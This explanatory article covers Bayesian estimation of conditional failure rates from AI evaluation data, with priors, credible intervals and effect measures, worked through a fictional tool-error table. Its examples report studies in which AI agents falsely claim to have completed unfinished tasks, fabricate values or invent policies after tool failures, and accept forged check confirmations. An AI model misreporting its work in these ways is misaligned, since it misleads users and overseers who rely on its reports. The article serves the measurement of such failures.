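# How certain are conditional failure rates estimated from AI evaluation data?

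## What a table of conditional failure rates contains

In an AI evaluation, researchers give an AI system a set of tasks and record how it does. A conditional failure rate is the probability that the system fails when a particular circumstance holds, for example when software it depends on has just returned an error. Evaluators estimate these rates by counting, usually to find out whether the system fails more often in that circumstance than without it. Counts from a few hundred tests give only a rough answer. Bayesian statistics expresses this uncertainty by giving the unknown rate a probability distribution and updating it on the data.

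A *prompt* is the fixed task or input the system receives, and a *run* is one attempt at one prompt. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Evaluators therefore often run each prompt several times. A *failure* is an outcome the evaluator has defined in advance as unwanted. It counts as 1, and any other outcome counts as 0. A *condition* is a recorded circumstance of a run that failure may depend on.

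A failure rate can depend heavily on what counts as failure. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents (language models that act through software tools) on filing an issue and writing a report in GitLab, a software project platform. In one condition, the test software gave the agent a forged confirmation that its work had passed a check. In the baseline setup, all 24 runs of GPT-4o mini left the correct issue and report behind, but only one also met the other requirements, which included a genuine check. The failure rate is therefore 0% if only a wrong issue or report counts as failure, and 96% if missing any other requirement also counts.

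Conditions need some care because an evaluator can either set one or merely record it. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) set the condition by showing six models a failed tool call and varying the instructions for the reply. Under ordinary instructions, 22.8% of 1,200 responses made an unsupported claim of success, compared with 0.8% when the instructions demanded separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) recorded a condition in a study of agents whose tools had changed without notice. In 97 runs, the agent made an outdated call and then read back the stored result, and it corrected the error in 94 of them (97%). But these agents had chosen to check, and they may differ in other ways from agents that did not. When Xu and colleagues instructed every agent to check, success rose from 46% to 91%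 where the documentation was complete. Checking therefore seems to help, but the 97% overstates what an evaluator would get by requiring it.

### A fictional evaluation

In this fictional example, an agent sometimes reports success on a task it did not finish. An evaluator counts each such report as a failure and suspects that failures are more common after a tool error, when a tool the agent called returns an error instead of a result. The evaluator runs the agent 10 times on each of 20 prompts with a tool error, and 10 times on each of 20 other prompts without one, which gives 200 runs of each kind.

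| Condition | Failures | Other outcomes | Runs | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool error | 12 | 188 | 200 | 6% |
| No tool error | 4 | 196 | 200 | 2% |

The 12 failures after a tool error came from three prompts, with 7 from one, 4 from another and 1 from a third. The 4 failures without a tool error all came from a single prompt. The other 36 prompts produced no failures.

AI agents sometimes report a task as done when they have failed it. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success and found 616 cases in 9,876 customer-service runs by eight families of models. It can be far more common. In Xu and colleagues' experiments with complete documentation, agents misled by out-of-date experience reported the task as done in 347 of the 348 runs they failed. AI companies also watch for false success. Anthropic, which develops the Claude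 models, has described a recent model as less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it completed a task.

### Reading the table in the right direction

The probability of failure given a tool error, which statisticians write P(failure | tool error), is the probability that both occur divided by the probability of a tool error:

P(failure | tool error) = P(failure and tool error) / P(tool error)

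In the fictional evaluation, the observed shares are 12/400 and 200/400. Dividing the first by the second gives 12/200, or 6%. The vertical bar means that the rate includes only runs that meet the condition.

A *conditional probability table* collects these quantities. It has one row for each combination of conditions and one column for each outcome. The entries in each row add up to 1 because some outcome must occur. With one yes-or-no condition and a yes-or-no outcome, the table has two rows. Here the evaluator would estimate them as 0.06 and 0.94 after a tool error, and 0.02 and 0.98 without one. These four numbers are estimates of the agent's actual probabilities, which are unknown.

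It is easy to read such a table backwards. Of the 16 failures, 12 came after a tool error, so P(tool error | failure) is 75%, while P(failure | tool error) is 6%. Someone who hears that three quarters of all failures follow tool errors may well conclude that tool errors are very dangerous, yet 94% of the runs with a tool error were fine. Bayes' theorem connects the two numbers:

P(tool error | failure) = P(failure | tool error) × P(tool error) / P(failure) = 0.06 × 0.5 / 0.04 = 0.75

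The 0.5 in the middle reflects only the evaluator's decision to include a tool error in half the runs. If there had been 2,000 runs without a tool error, still failing at 2%, they would have produced 40 failures, and the share of failures that followed a tool error would have dropped to 12 in 52, or 23%, even though the agent was the same. Evaluators who want to describe the agent therefore put the condition after the bar.

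In Advani's data, 616 of the 1,730 runs with an unfinished task were false successes. The probability of false success given an unfinished task was therefore about 36%, but the probability of an unfinished task given false success is 100% by definition.

### A published table

Tables of this kind are already in use. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on questions that required it to use a lookup tool, which always returned an unusable response. The questions were about invented internal records, such as the balance of a particular account, so the model had no other way to find the answer. A reply counted as a failure if it was dishonest, meaning that it either stated a value the tool's response could not support or declined for a made-up reason, such as a policy that did not exist. A larger Google model labelled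 the replies.

The condition was the type of tool failure, with 86 items for each of eight types. The results below are for a prompt that told the model to base its answer on the tool's output. Sethi and colleagues report percentages, from which the counts can be calculated.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted value | 39 of 86 | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value | 20 of 86 | 23.3% |
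| Outdated or unavailable value | 16 of 86 | 18.6% |
| Response without the needed field | 12 of 86 | 14.0% |
| Empty result | 7 of 86 | 8.1% |
| Response cut off early | 3 of 86 | 3.5% |
| Server error | 0 of 86 | 0.0% |
| Timeout | 0 of 86 | 0.0% |

The response had the status "ok" in the first six rows, even though it contained nothing usable, and an error status in the last two, where the model was always honest. The difference is large, and Sethi and colleagues found the same pattern under other prompts. Still, 0 of 86 doesn't show that the rate is zero, and 3 of 86 is weak evidence that cut-off responses are safer than empty ones. For the overall rate, 97 of 688 or 14.1%, they give a 95% interval from about 8% to 21%, computed by resampling whole subject areas because questions within an area share a template. They give no intervals for the eight separate rows.

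The table also has no row for a tool that worked, so readers can compare types of tool failure with each other but can't tell whether a tool failure makes dishonesty more likely. Gupta includes such a row. With no injected fault, GPT-4o mini in the baseline setup fell short of full success in 2 of 24 runs. With a one-second rate limit, a temporary refusal that a server sends when it receives too many requests, it fell short in 12 of 24. Both sets of runs used the same six tasks, so differences between tasks cannot explain the gap. The two rows in the fictional evaluation, however, use different prompts, so some of the difference between 6% and 2% could come from the prompts rather than the tool errors.

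### Tables as the parameters of a Bayesian network

Conditional probability tables are also used in Bayesian networks, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised as a language for reasoning with probabilities. A Bayesian network has a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows for direct dependence, and no path of arrows leads back to its starting node. Each node has a table with one row for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Van Allen, Greiner and Hooper (2001), in *Bayesian Error-Bars for Belief Net Inference*, use a small example with four yes-or-no variables. The first points to the second and third, and both of those point to the fourth, whose table therefore has four rows. Multiplying the matching entry from each table gives the probability of any complete combination of values. The tables are the network's parameters, since they supply the probabilities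 that the diagram leaves unspecified. The fictional evaluation corresponds to about the smallest possible network, a single arrow from tool error to failure. Larger networks appear in work on AI risk. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, say that Bayesian networks make dependencies explicit, such as a late stage of a cyberattack that can succeed only if the earlier stages did, and allow estimates to change as new evidence arrives. They also warn that large networks are hard to compute with and that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated numbers for the tables.

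### How sure the evaluator can be

Decisions often depend on how likely a score was to fall on the other side of a threshold, which a percentage alone doesn't show. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a hypothetical rule under which a model becomes a concern once it answers more than 25% of a benchmark correctly. A score of 75% is easy to classify. But it would be odd to call 24.9% harmless and 25.1% risky when either score could have fallen on the other side of the threshold.

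The Bayesian approach uses a probability distribution to represent uncertainty about each unknown rate. The evaluator starts with a *prior*, which describes their beliefs about the rate before seeing the data. An evaluator with no particular opinion might choose a flat prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data under each candidate rate. Suppose for now that the 200 runs with a tool error were independent, each with the same probability of failure. The probability of exactly 12 failures, the number observed, would be about 11.8% if the true rate were 6%, 1.5% if it were 10%, and 0.06% if it were 2%. The observed result is therefore about 200 times as probable under a rate of 6% as under 2%, but it doesn't rule out 5%, 7.3% or 10%.

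The *posterior* describes what the evaluator should believe about the failure rate after seeing the data. It is the prior multiplied by the likelihood, rescaled so that the total is 1. The usual prior for a failure rate is a Beta distribution, which reduces the calculation to adding counts. A *credible interval* is a range that contains the rate with a stated posterior probability, such as 95%.

Van Allen and colleagues show why the width of such an interval matters. Suppose an expert insists that a probability is 0.5, but the estimate from a network built from data is 0.30. If the 99.9% interval is 0.30 plus or minus 0.04, either the expert or the network is probably wrong. If it is 0.30 plus or minus 0.25, the two figures don't really conflict yet, and more data may be worth collecting.

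All of this assumes that runs behave like coin tosses, which statisticians call *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d. Identically distributed means that every run in a given row of the table has the same probability of failure. Independent means that if you already know that probability, the result of one run doesn't help you predict the result of any other. Luettgau and colleagues describe pass-or-fail results as a series of independent yes-or-no trials, although they also build models that group repeated runs by prompt and prompts by subject area.

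The runs in the fictional data look nothing like independent trials with the same chance of failure. If every run with a tool error independently had a 6% chance of failing, only about 1 in 3.5 million prompts would have 7 or more failures in 10 runs.

It is still unclear how sure the evaluator can be that tool errors raise the failure rate, when the whole difference comes to eight failures, and whether it matters that the failures come from so few prompts. Without its worst prompt, the tool-error row would have 5 failures in 190 runs, or 2.6%. All the failures in the other row came from a single prompt.

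## From counts to a distribution for each failure rate

Bayesian updating turns the counts in each row of the table into a distribution for that row's failure rate. The basic calculation treats the runs within each row as independent. Failures in the fictional data are clustered, so the resulting intervals are too narrow, but methods that allow for clustering build on the same calculation.

### Updating one row

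Let p be the unknown failure rate. A Beta distribution has two positive parameters, a and b, and its density at each rate between 0 and 1 is proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1)

With a = b = 1 the density is flat, which is the uniform prior. A larger a moves probability towards high failure rates, and a larger b moves it towards low ones. If the evaluator then sees k failures in n runs, the likelihood is proportional to

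p^k × (1−p)^(n−k)

Multiplying the two expressions adds the exponents, and the result has the form of another Beta distribution. A Beta(a, b) prior with k failures in n runs therefore gives the posterior

Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

The posterior's mean m and its variance are

m = (a + k) / (a + b + n)

variance = m(1 − m) / (a + b + n + 1)

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean, a/(a + b), and the observed rate, k/n, with weights a + b and n, so the prior counts for as much as a + b runs. Cano, Gómez-Olmedo and Moral (2007), in *Credal Nets with Probabilities Estimated with an Extreme Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, call a + b the *equivalent sample size*. The uniform prior has an equivalent sample size of 2, as if the evaluator had already seen one failure and one run without failure.

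In the fictional evaluation, a uniform prior gives these results:

| Condition | Posterior | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool error | Beta(13, 189) | 6.4% | 1.7 points | 3.5% to 10.2% |
| No tool error | Beta(5, 197) | 2.5% | 1.1 points | 0.8% to 5.0% |

The means lie slightly above the observed 6% and 2% because of the one imagined failure. Each interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end, and each extends further above its mean than below it because the rates are close to zero and can't be negative. The posterior also gives the probability that a rate exceeds a threshold. For example, the probability that the failure rate after a tool error exceeds 10% is about 3%. The two intervals overlap between 3.5% and 5.0%, but whether tool errors raise the failure rate depends on the distribution of the difference between the two rates,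 which the overlap doesn't show.

Ignoring this spread can cause accuracy guarantees to fail. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, studied models that choose among options and assign each a probability. Software can accept a model's answer when its probability clears a threshold, which the operator picks to guarantee some accuracy among the accepted answers. When Brom picked the threshold from the observed accuracy alone, the guarantee failed in 147 of 190 evaluations. A method that accepts a threshold only if a statistical bound supports it kept the guarantee in all 190.

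### Several kinds of failure and several rows

Some evaluations distinguish more than two outcomes. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, treat an answer from a language model as correct, partly correct, badly formatted or refused, for instance. The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution to such cases. It has one parameter αᵢ for each outcome i, and updating again means adding counts: if outcome i occurred nᵢ times, its parameter becomes αᵢ + nᵢ. With A for the sum of the updated parameters, the posterior mean of each outcome's probability is its updated parameter divided by A. Van Allen and colleagues also give the covariance between the probabilities of two different outcomes with means mᵢ and mⱼ:

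covariance = −mᵢmⱼ / (A + 1)

The correlation between two failure rates is negative because the probabilities add up to 1, so if one kind of failure is more common than expected, less probability remains for everything else. Hariri and colleagues use this distribution to derive exact formulas for the mean and standard deviation of any weighted score. An evaluator could therefore count a dangerous failure as ten times as bad as a harmless one and report the uncertainty in the resulting score.

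Splitting failures into types can change the prior on the total failure rate, though. Suppose that in 9 of the 12 failures after a tool error the agent claimed to have finished a task it had barely begun, and in the other 3 it left out only one step. A flat Dirichlet prior gives each of the three outcomes a parameter of 1, so the posterior parameters are 10, 4 and 189. The mean total failure rate rises from 6.4% before the split to 14/203, or 6.9%, although there are still 12 failures in 200 runs. It rises because the flat prior over three outcomes contains two imagined failures and only one imagined run without failure.

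A table with several rows needs a joint prior over all the rows' failure rates. Van Allen and colleagues assume the rows are independent before any data arrive, so learning one row's failure rate would not change the evaluator's beliefs about another's. If each run also contributes to only one row, the rows stay independent after the update, and the evaluator can treat each one separately. In the fictional evaluation, the 200 runs without a tool error therefore have no effect on the Beta(13, 189) posterior.

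Assuming that the failure rates in different rows are independent is convenient but often implausible. An agent that misreports its work half the time under ordinary conditions probably also does so quite often after a tool error. The independence assumption discards that information. This matters little when a row has 200 runs, but it matters a lot when a row has only five, and models that share information between rows can then give better estimates.

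### Rows with no failures, or no runs

If a row has no failures in n runs, the uniform prior leads to a Beta(1, n + 1) posterior. The probability that the true rate exceeds some value u is then (1 − u)^(n+1). Setting this to 5% and solving for u gives the 95% upper bound:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1))

For 50 runs without a failure, the bound is 5.7%. The rule of three approximates it as 3/n, which gives 6%. The usual two-sided interval is a poor summary here because it runs from 0.05% to 7.0% and so excludes zero, the rate that best fits a record with no failures.

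Sethi and colleagues found no dishonest replies in 86 items for each of two types of tool failure. If the items were independent, the same formula would give an upper bound of 3.4% for each type. That is almost the same as the 3.5% they observed for responses cut off early, so the table provides little basis for ranking the three types.

AI developers often report that a model produced no harmful output in a safety test. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates an upper bound on the failure rate from such a result, using a standard non-Bayesian formula that has n in place of n + 1 in the formula above. With no failures in 520 prompts, the bound is 0.57%, and with none in 2,100, it is 0.14%.

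How strong the evidence from a clean result (no failures) is depends on how rare the failure is. If the true rate is 1%, a test with 520 independent prompts has a 0.5% chance of producing no failures. At a rate of 0.1% the chance is 59%, and at 0.01% it is 95%. Kaur also compares how probable a clean result is under two candidate rates. No failures in 520 prompts is about 14 times as probable under a rate of 0.5% as under 1%, but only 1.3 times as probable under 0.05% as under 0.1%. A clean result is therefore good evidence that a developer has halved a failure rate of 1 in 100, but almost no evidence that it has halved one of 1 in 1,000.

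An evaluator can also use this calculation to decide how many runs without a failure to require. For a system with a true failure rate of 1% to have less than a 5% chance of passing, the test needs 299 runs. For a rate of 0.1%, it needs 2,995. Many good systems would fail such a test. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) puts the chance that a system with a true rate of 0.5% passes the 1% test at about 22%, so a system with half the allowed failure rate would fail almost four times in five. A longer test that allowed a few failures would reject fewer good systems, but it would take more runs. All of these numbers assume that the outcome of one run doesn't affect the next.

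A row with no runs has k = 0 and n = 0, so its posterior is the same as its prior. A uniform prior gives a mean of 50% and a 95% interval from 2.5% to 97.5%. Software will still print the 50%, which a reader could mistake for a finding, so it is better to mark the row as untested.

### How much the prior matters

A uniform prior is rather pessimistic about a system that its developers expect to fail rarely, even though it may seem neutral. It assigns a 95% probability to failure rates above 5% and only 1% to rates below 1%. A common alternative is the *Jeffreys prior*, Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight near 0 and 1 and assigns about 6% to rates below 1%. It is appealing because the rule used to derive it gives equivalent priors whether the analyst works with the failure rate or a transformation of it, such as the odds.

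*Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) lists the equivalent sample sizes of several standard priors for a variable with d possible outcomes: d for the uniform prior, d/2 for Jeffreys, 1 for Perks and 0 for Haldane. After ten runs without a failure, Haldane's prior puts all the probability on a failure rate of exactly zero, which ten runs can't justify. This makes it a poor choice here, although it may look the most neutral because it adds nothing to the data.

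An *informative* prior uses earlier evidence. Hariri and colleagues add the counts from earlier runs to a uniform prior, and suggest that these runs could come from an older version of the model or from the base model before further training. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a similar method for repeated benchmark tests, using a different family of distributions. Centring the prior on the model's known score makes early estimates more accurate and can let the evaluator stop sooner. Earlier evidence can mislead if the new version behaves differently, but an evaluator can limit this risk by giving old runs less weight. If an older agent failed in 10 of 200 runs and each old run counts as a tenth of a new one, the prior is Beta(1, 19), with a mean of 5% and an equivalent sample size of 20.

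A further option is to use many priors at once. The statistician Peter Walley argued that no single distribution can represent complete ignorance. As *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) explains, he proved that the only coherent way to satisfy two natural principles of ignorance is to let the probability of every uncertain event lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Unfortunately, someone who starts from there can never learn anything. Walley's compromise, the *imprecise Dirichlet model*, fixes the equivalent sample size, s, and considers every Dirichlet prior of that size. Cano and colleagues give the resulting range for the posterior mean, which for a failure rate is

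k / (n + s) to (k + s) / (n + s)

At one end of the range, all the imagined runs are successes, and at the other they are all failures. Walley suggested a value of s between 1 and 2. With no data the range is 0% to 100%, so readers can tell when a row is untested. The range also stays the same when the evaluator splits failures into types, which avoids the jump from 6.4% to 6.9% above.

The choice of prior affects a row with no failures in 10 runs very differently from the fictional tool-error row. The last line of this table shows the range of means across all the priors in the model, and the lowest and highest limits that any of them gives.

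| Prior | Equivalent runs | Mean, 0 of 10 | 95% upper bound, 0 of 10 | Mean, 12 of 200 | 95% interval, 12 of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 2 | 8.3% | 23.8% | 6.4% | 3.5% to 10.2% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 1 | 4.5% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 3.3% to 9.9% |
| Informative, Beta(1, 19) | 20 | 3.3% | 9.8% | 5.9% | 3.2% to 9.4% |
| Imprecise Dirichlet, s = 2 | 2 | 0% to 16.7% | 36.4% | 5.9% to 6.9% | 3.1% to 10.8% |

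With 12 failures in 200 runs, the choice of prior is unlikely to change anyone's decision. But when there are no failures in 10 runs, the upper bound ranges from about 10% to 36% depending on the prior. Much of the apparent precision under the informative prior comes from the prior itself, which had an upper bound of 14.6% before any runs.

*Distances between nested densities* (2015) gives a formula for how far apart the uniform and Jeffreys posteriors can be, measured as the average distance probability must move to turn one into the other. The distance is between 3.8 and 4.3 percentage points for 0 failures in 10 runs, and about 0.22 points for 12 failures in 200. It is roughly inversely proportional to the number of runs, and shrinks faster if about half the runs fail.

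The imprecise model also requires an arbitrary choice, the value of s. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), which concerns parts of a system that fail together, concludes that s = 2 makes the range of means shrink too quickly when counts are zero. After ten runs without a failure, the upper end of that range is 16.7% with s = 2 and 50% with s = 10.

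The same work favours a range of values for s when the evaluator has real prior information, because this exposes conflicts between the prior and the data. Suppose experts expect a failure rate between 1% and 2%, and their opinion is worth between 10 and 100 runs (s from 10 to 100). If the agent then fails in 3 of 200 runs, the posterior mean lies between 1.3% and 1.7%. If it fails in 12 of 200, the mean lies between 4.3% and 5.8%. The wider range is a sign that the experts were probably wrong, which a single Beta prior would not show because it would average the two sources into one estimate.

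### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Many evaluators still use an interval from the central limit theorem, or CLT, which says that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. For an observed failure rate r, the 95% interval is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

This gives an interval of 2.7% to 9.3% for the tool-error row. The formula doesn't work when there are no failures, because r is then 0 and the interval has no width, which makes the rate appear certain after any number of runs.

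Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how much this matters using simulated data with known true rates. In their general design, they drew 100 true rates and generated 200 datasets from each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000. They then computed intervals by several methods and measured *coverage*, the share of intervals that contain the true value. In the simplest experiment, the true rates were uniform between 0 and 1 and the questions were independent. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the CLT contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. The CLT intervals did worse with fewer questions. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, also fell short.

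Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior had close to the right coverage at every size, and so did a much older non-Bayesian method, the *Wilson interval*. It contains every candidate rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Because the standard error depends on the candidate rate instead of the observed one, the interval doesn't shrink to zero width when there are no failures. In the fictional evaluation, the Wilson intervals are 3.5% to 10.2% and 0.8% to 5.0%, the same as the Bayesian ones to one decimal place. For a single rate and independent runs, an evaluator who would rather not use a prior can use Wilson with no loss. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either, and they base their case for Bayesian methods on harder problems, such as related questions and comparisons between models.

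The Bayesian intervals were also bound to do well in this experiment, because 95% credible intervals have 95% coverage on average when the true rates come from a uniform distribution and the analyst uses a uniform prior. Coverage can still be poor at particular rates. For example, with a true failure rate of 2% and 30 runs, the uniform-prior interval contains the true rate in only 88% of samples, compared with 98% for Wilson, because the Bayesian interval's lower end is already just above 2% when a sample has two failures.

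Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested rare outcomes more directly, with 12 fixed rates from 2% to 98% and mostly between 15 and 100 items. These were the results for nominal 95% intervals:

| Method | Average coverage | Lowest coverage in any setting |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 82.6% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 95.6% | 89.0% |
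| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% |

The CLT interval does so badly because small samples often contain no rare failures. At a true rate of 2%, about 74% of samples of 15 runs have no failures, and each of those produces an interval containing only zero. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage for independent runs, is the safest of the four but also the widest. Jeffreys did about as well as Wilson, and Arawjo recommends Wilson mainly to use non-Bayesian methods throughout.

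One objection to the Bayesian approach is that the prior is arbitrary and that an unjustified prior biases the result. Bowyer and colleagues reply that they use uniform priors so that the data determine the error bars. They agree that informative priors can give tighter intervals but risk being wrong. They also tested the uniform prior when true success rates clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%. The Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but this problem faded fairly quickly as the data grew, and coverage generally stayed at or above that of the CLT intervals.

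This works well for rates in the middle of the range, but those tests don't cover the failure rates of 1% or 2% that matter in many safety evaluations. At such low rates, the choice of prior can change an upper bound substantially, as the row with no failures in 10 runs shows. Non-Bayesian methods don't entirely avoid the problem, because some of their standard bounds are equivalent to Bayesian bounds with particular priors. A Bayesian would get the upper end of a Clopper–Pearson interval by adding one imagined failure to the data, and the lower end by adding one imagined success. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011), which deals with loans that almost never default, interprets upper bounds this way and calls the corresponding prior conservative. When a row has few or no failures, an evaluator should therefore name the prior and show the bound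 under at least one other.

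## Measuring how strongly failure depends on a condition

Each row of the table now has its own posterior, but the evaluator wants to know how much more often the agent fails after a tool error. That calls for a number that compares the two rows, with a posterior of its own. Let p₁ be the failure rate after a tool error and p₀ the rate without one. Evaluators can choose among four common measures:

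| Measure | Formula | Observed value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | p₁ − p₀ | 4 points | How many more failures are there per 100 runs? |
| Risk ratio | p₁ / p₀ | 3.0 | How many times as common are failures? |
| Odds ratio | [p₁/(1−p₁)] / [p₀/(1−p₀)] | 3.1 | By what factor do the odds of failure differ? |
| Mutual information | Given below | 0.008 bits | How much does knowing the condition help in predicting failure? |

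The risk difference is the most useful measure for decisions about cost, because it gives the number of extra failures per run. If the observed rates were exact, 10,000 runs with a tool error would produce 400 more failures than 10,000 runs without one. If the rates were instead 0.006% and 0.002%, the risk ratio would still be 3, but 10,000 runs with a tool error would produce less than one extra failure.

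These two measures can lead to different conclusions about where a condition matters more. Suppose tool errors raise one agent's failure rate from 2% to 6% and a less reliable agent's from 20% to 26%. The less reliable agent has the larger difference (6 points against 4) but the smaller ratio (1.3 against 3). Medical statisticians have the same problem when they ask whether a drug works equally well in different groups of patients. The answer depends on the scale used to measure the effect, as Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026) note in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*.

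The odds of failure are the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure. When failures are rare, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio, but the gap grows as failures become common. If the failure rate goes from 50% to 75%, the risk ratio is 1.5 and the odds ratio is 3. The odds ratio doesn't depend on how many runs with and without a tool error the evaluator included, unlike the share of failures that followed a tool error.

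The odds ratio also has an awkward property, which statisticians call non-collapsibility. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and some condition raises the failure rate from 20% to 50% on easy prompts and from 50% to 80% on hard ones. The odds ratio is 4 in both groups. Over all prompts, the rate rises from 35% to 65%, which is an odds ratio of 3.4. Two evaluators can therefore report different odds ratios for the same agent if only one of them separates the prompts by difficulty. The risk difference, by contrast, is 30 percentage points both in each group and overall.

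Mutual information measures how far the condition and the outcome are from being independent:

I = Σ P(c, f) × log₂[ P(c, f) / (P(c) × P(f)) ]

The sum covers every combination of a condition c and an outcome f. In the fictional data, someone who knows only that 4% of runs fail has 0.242 bits of uncertainty about each outcome. Learning whether there was a tool error reduces this by about 3%, to 0.234 bits. The reduction is small because most runs succeed either way. Mutual information can handle conditions with many values and outcomes of several kinds, whereas the other measures compare only two rates at a time. But it is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the condition raises or lowers the failure rate. It also depends on how common the condition is. If only 1% of runs had a tool error and the two failure rates stayed the same, the mutual information would be about 0.0004 bits.

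### Getting a posterior for each measure

The two row posteriors are enough to give a posterior for any of these measures. The method, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for comparing language models, needs only a few lines of code:

1. Draw a value of p₁ from its posterior, Beta(13, 189), and a value of p₀ from Beta(5, 197).
2. Calculate the measure from the pair. If the draws are 7.1% and 1.9%, for instance, the difference is 5.2 points, the risk ratio is 3.7 and the odds ratio is 3.9.
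3. Repeat this several thousand times. The results are draws from the posterior of the measure.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the 95% credible interval, and count the share of draws in which p₁ is larger than p₀.

The fourth step gives the probability that the agent fails more often after a tool error. Bowyer and colleagues' sample code uses 2,000 draws, which here gives a simulation error of about 0.3 percentage points in that probability. More draws reduce the error.

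The evaluator can also get a good answer for the risk difference by hand. Its mean is 6.4% − 2.5%, which comes to 4.0 points using the unrounded rates. The two rates are independent, so their variances add, and the standard deviation of the difference is √(1.7² + 1.1²), or 2.0 points. The mean is about 1.94 standard deviations above zero, so a normal approximation gives a probability of about 0.97 that tool errors go with a higher failure rate. The exact probability is 0.978.

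| Measure | Centre of the posterior | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 4.0 points (mean) | 0.1 to 8.1 points |
| Risk ratio | 2.7 (median) | 1.0 to 8.6 |
| Odds ratio | 2.8 (median) | 1.0 to 9.2 |

So if the runs were independent, the evaluator could be fairly confident that failure is more common with tool errors, but would know very little about how much more common. It might be barely more common or more than eight times as common. The ratios are especially uncertain because p₀, which is estimated from four failures, is in the denominator.

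For mutual information, there are formulas that make simulation unnecessary. Hutter and Zaffalon (2008), in *Distribution of Mutual Information from Complete and Incomplete Data*, derived the exact posterior mean and approximations for the variance. For a table with r conditions and s outcomes, the mean is approximately

J + (r − 1)(s − 1) / (2(n + 1))

where J is the mutual information calculated from the counts, using natural logarithms, and n is the total count. Both include the prior's imagined runs. With one imagined run in each of the four cells, the fictional data give a mean of about 0.009 bits and a standard deviation of about 0.007 bits.

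The second term in the formula is always positive, so the posterior mean would have been about 0.002 bits even if the observed failure rates had been identical and J had been zero. A positive mean alone is therefore not evidence of dependence. Hutter and Zaffalon point out that when J is zero, the standard deviation is about as large as the mean, which correctly indicates that the true value could be zero.

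### Why comparing two intervals by eye is a poor test

The probability that the first rate is higher is 0.978, even though the credible intervals for the two rows overlap. Many readers would wrongly conclude from the overlap that the evaluation found no clear difference.

Judging a difference by whether the two 95% intervals overlap is too strict, because it in effect adds the two uncertainties together. The intervals separate only if the rates differ by roughly 1.96 × (1.7 + 1.1), or 5.5 points. But both rates are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions, so the standard deviation of the difference is only 2.0 points, and a gap of about 4 points is enough for the difference's 95% interval to exclude zero.

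The mistake is common in other fields too. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a guide to household health surveys, explains that two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant at the 5% level, although intervals that don't overlap do imply a significant difference. In a typical simulation in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, with 10,000 pairs of samples from the same distribution, the 95% intervals overlapped 99.5% of the time, so requiring a gap between them gave false alarms in about 0.5% of cases instead of 5%. Using 84% intervals came closest to a 5% test. An evaluator could plot those, but reporting the interval for the difference itself is simpler.

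### How well the intervals for a comparison work

Comparing two conditions is mathematically the same as comparing two models on separate questions. Bowyer and colleagues simulated the model comparison using the same design as for a single rate, but gave each of the two models its own true success rate. They then checked how often each kind of interval contained the true difference or odds ratio.

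The interval based on the central limit theorem had coverage far below its target in small samples. It again has zero width if neither row has a failure. With 10 runs in each row and true rates of 6% and 2%, that would happen 44% of the time. Replacing the normal distribution with the wider *t*-distribution improved coverage, but with very few questions the intervals were too wide to be useful. Bayesian intervals had coverage close to the target at every sample size, for both the difference and the odds ratio. As in the experiment with a single rate, the matching prior gave them an advantage.

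For the odds ratio, Bowyer and colleagues also tested intervals based on *Fisher's exact test*, a standard non-Bayesian method. The test treats the total number of failures as fixed and is used to calculate how likely each split of them between the rows would be if the condition made no difference. In the fictional data, if 16 failures fell at random among 400 runs, the chance of 4 or fewer in the row without a tool error would be 3.5%. Intervals based on this test always have at least the stated coverage, but in the simulations they were much too wide when samples were small.

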